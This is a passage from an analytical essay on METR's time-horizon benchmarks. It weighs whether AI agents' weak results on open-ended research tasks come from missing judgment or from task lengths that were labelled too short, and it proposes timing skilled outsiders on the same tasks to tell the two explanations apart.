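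Two questions is a very small sample, and authors who have already answered a question may be hard to please. But rejection by knowledgeable colleagues is the normal way for research to fail, and METR's automatically scored tasks have no equivalent.

### Missing judgment or mislabelled length

There are two possible explanations for why agents that complete week-long benchmark tasks do badly at open-ended work. Judgment may be a separate ability that need not improve as developers train models on longer checkable tasks. Or people may have greatly underestimated the length of the open-ended tasks, in which case the time horizon is still a sound measure.

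Some tasks may be labelled too short because METR's task times exclude the time people previously spent gaining relevant experience. A METR researcher might sketch a useful evaluation in two days, but only after years of seeing evaluations fail. A capable engineer from outside might need months to do equally well, most of them spent learning what METR already knows, including why earlier designs failed. Months is the fairer label for a model that starts with only the written instructions, so we should expect a model with a week-long horizon to fail.

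Models' scoring of philosophical arguments is harder to explain this way. Reading and marking an argument takes minutes or perhaps an hour, and requires no knowledge of METR's past projects. Models trained on most of the world's published philosophy should have plenty of background. If they still do worse than people, they seem to lack something that more working time wouldn't supply. However, if the right mark is based on other people's opinions, a model with unusual but defensible views will lose points for disagreeing.

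The messiness ratings fit either explanation. Agents do worse on messier tasks of equal recorded length, and the conversion above expresses that penalty as extra length. But being able to convert the penalty doesn't show that length causes it. An agent that can't read French does as badly on a one-hour French task as on a very long English one, so its lack of French could be converted into extra length too.

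If the labels are wrong, success on open-ended work should rise along with benchmark horizons, a year or two behind, and giving a model the missing background should help a lot. If judgment is a separate ability, it will improve only when developers find a way to train it, and open-ended work could fall further behind the benchmarks. OpenAI's figures support the first prediction for the delegated tasks it could score, since unassisted success doubled in seven months. They include little evidence about planning, because researchers rarely delegated it.

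METR could test whether length explains the models' failures on the judgment tasks by timing skilled outsiders on them, with the same instructions and files. If most outsiders also failed to design a useful evaluation in a week, the task would be longer than a week, and the models' failure would be expected. If the outsiders succeeded in two days, the models would have failed a two-day task despite a week-long horizon, so length could not be the reason.
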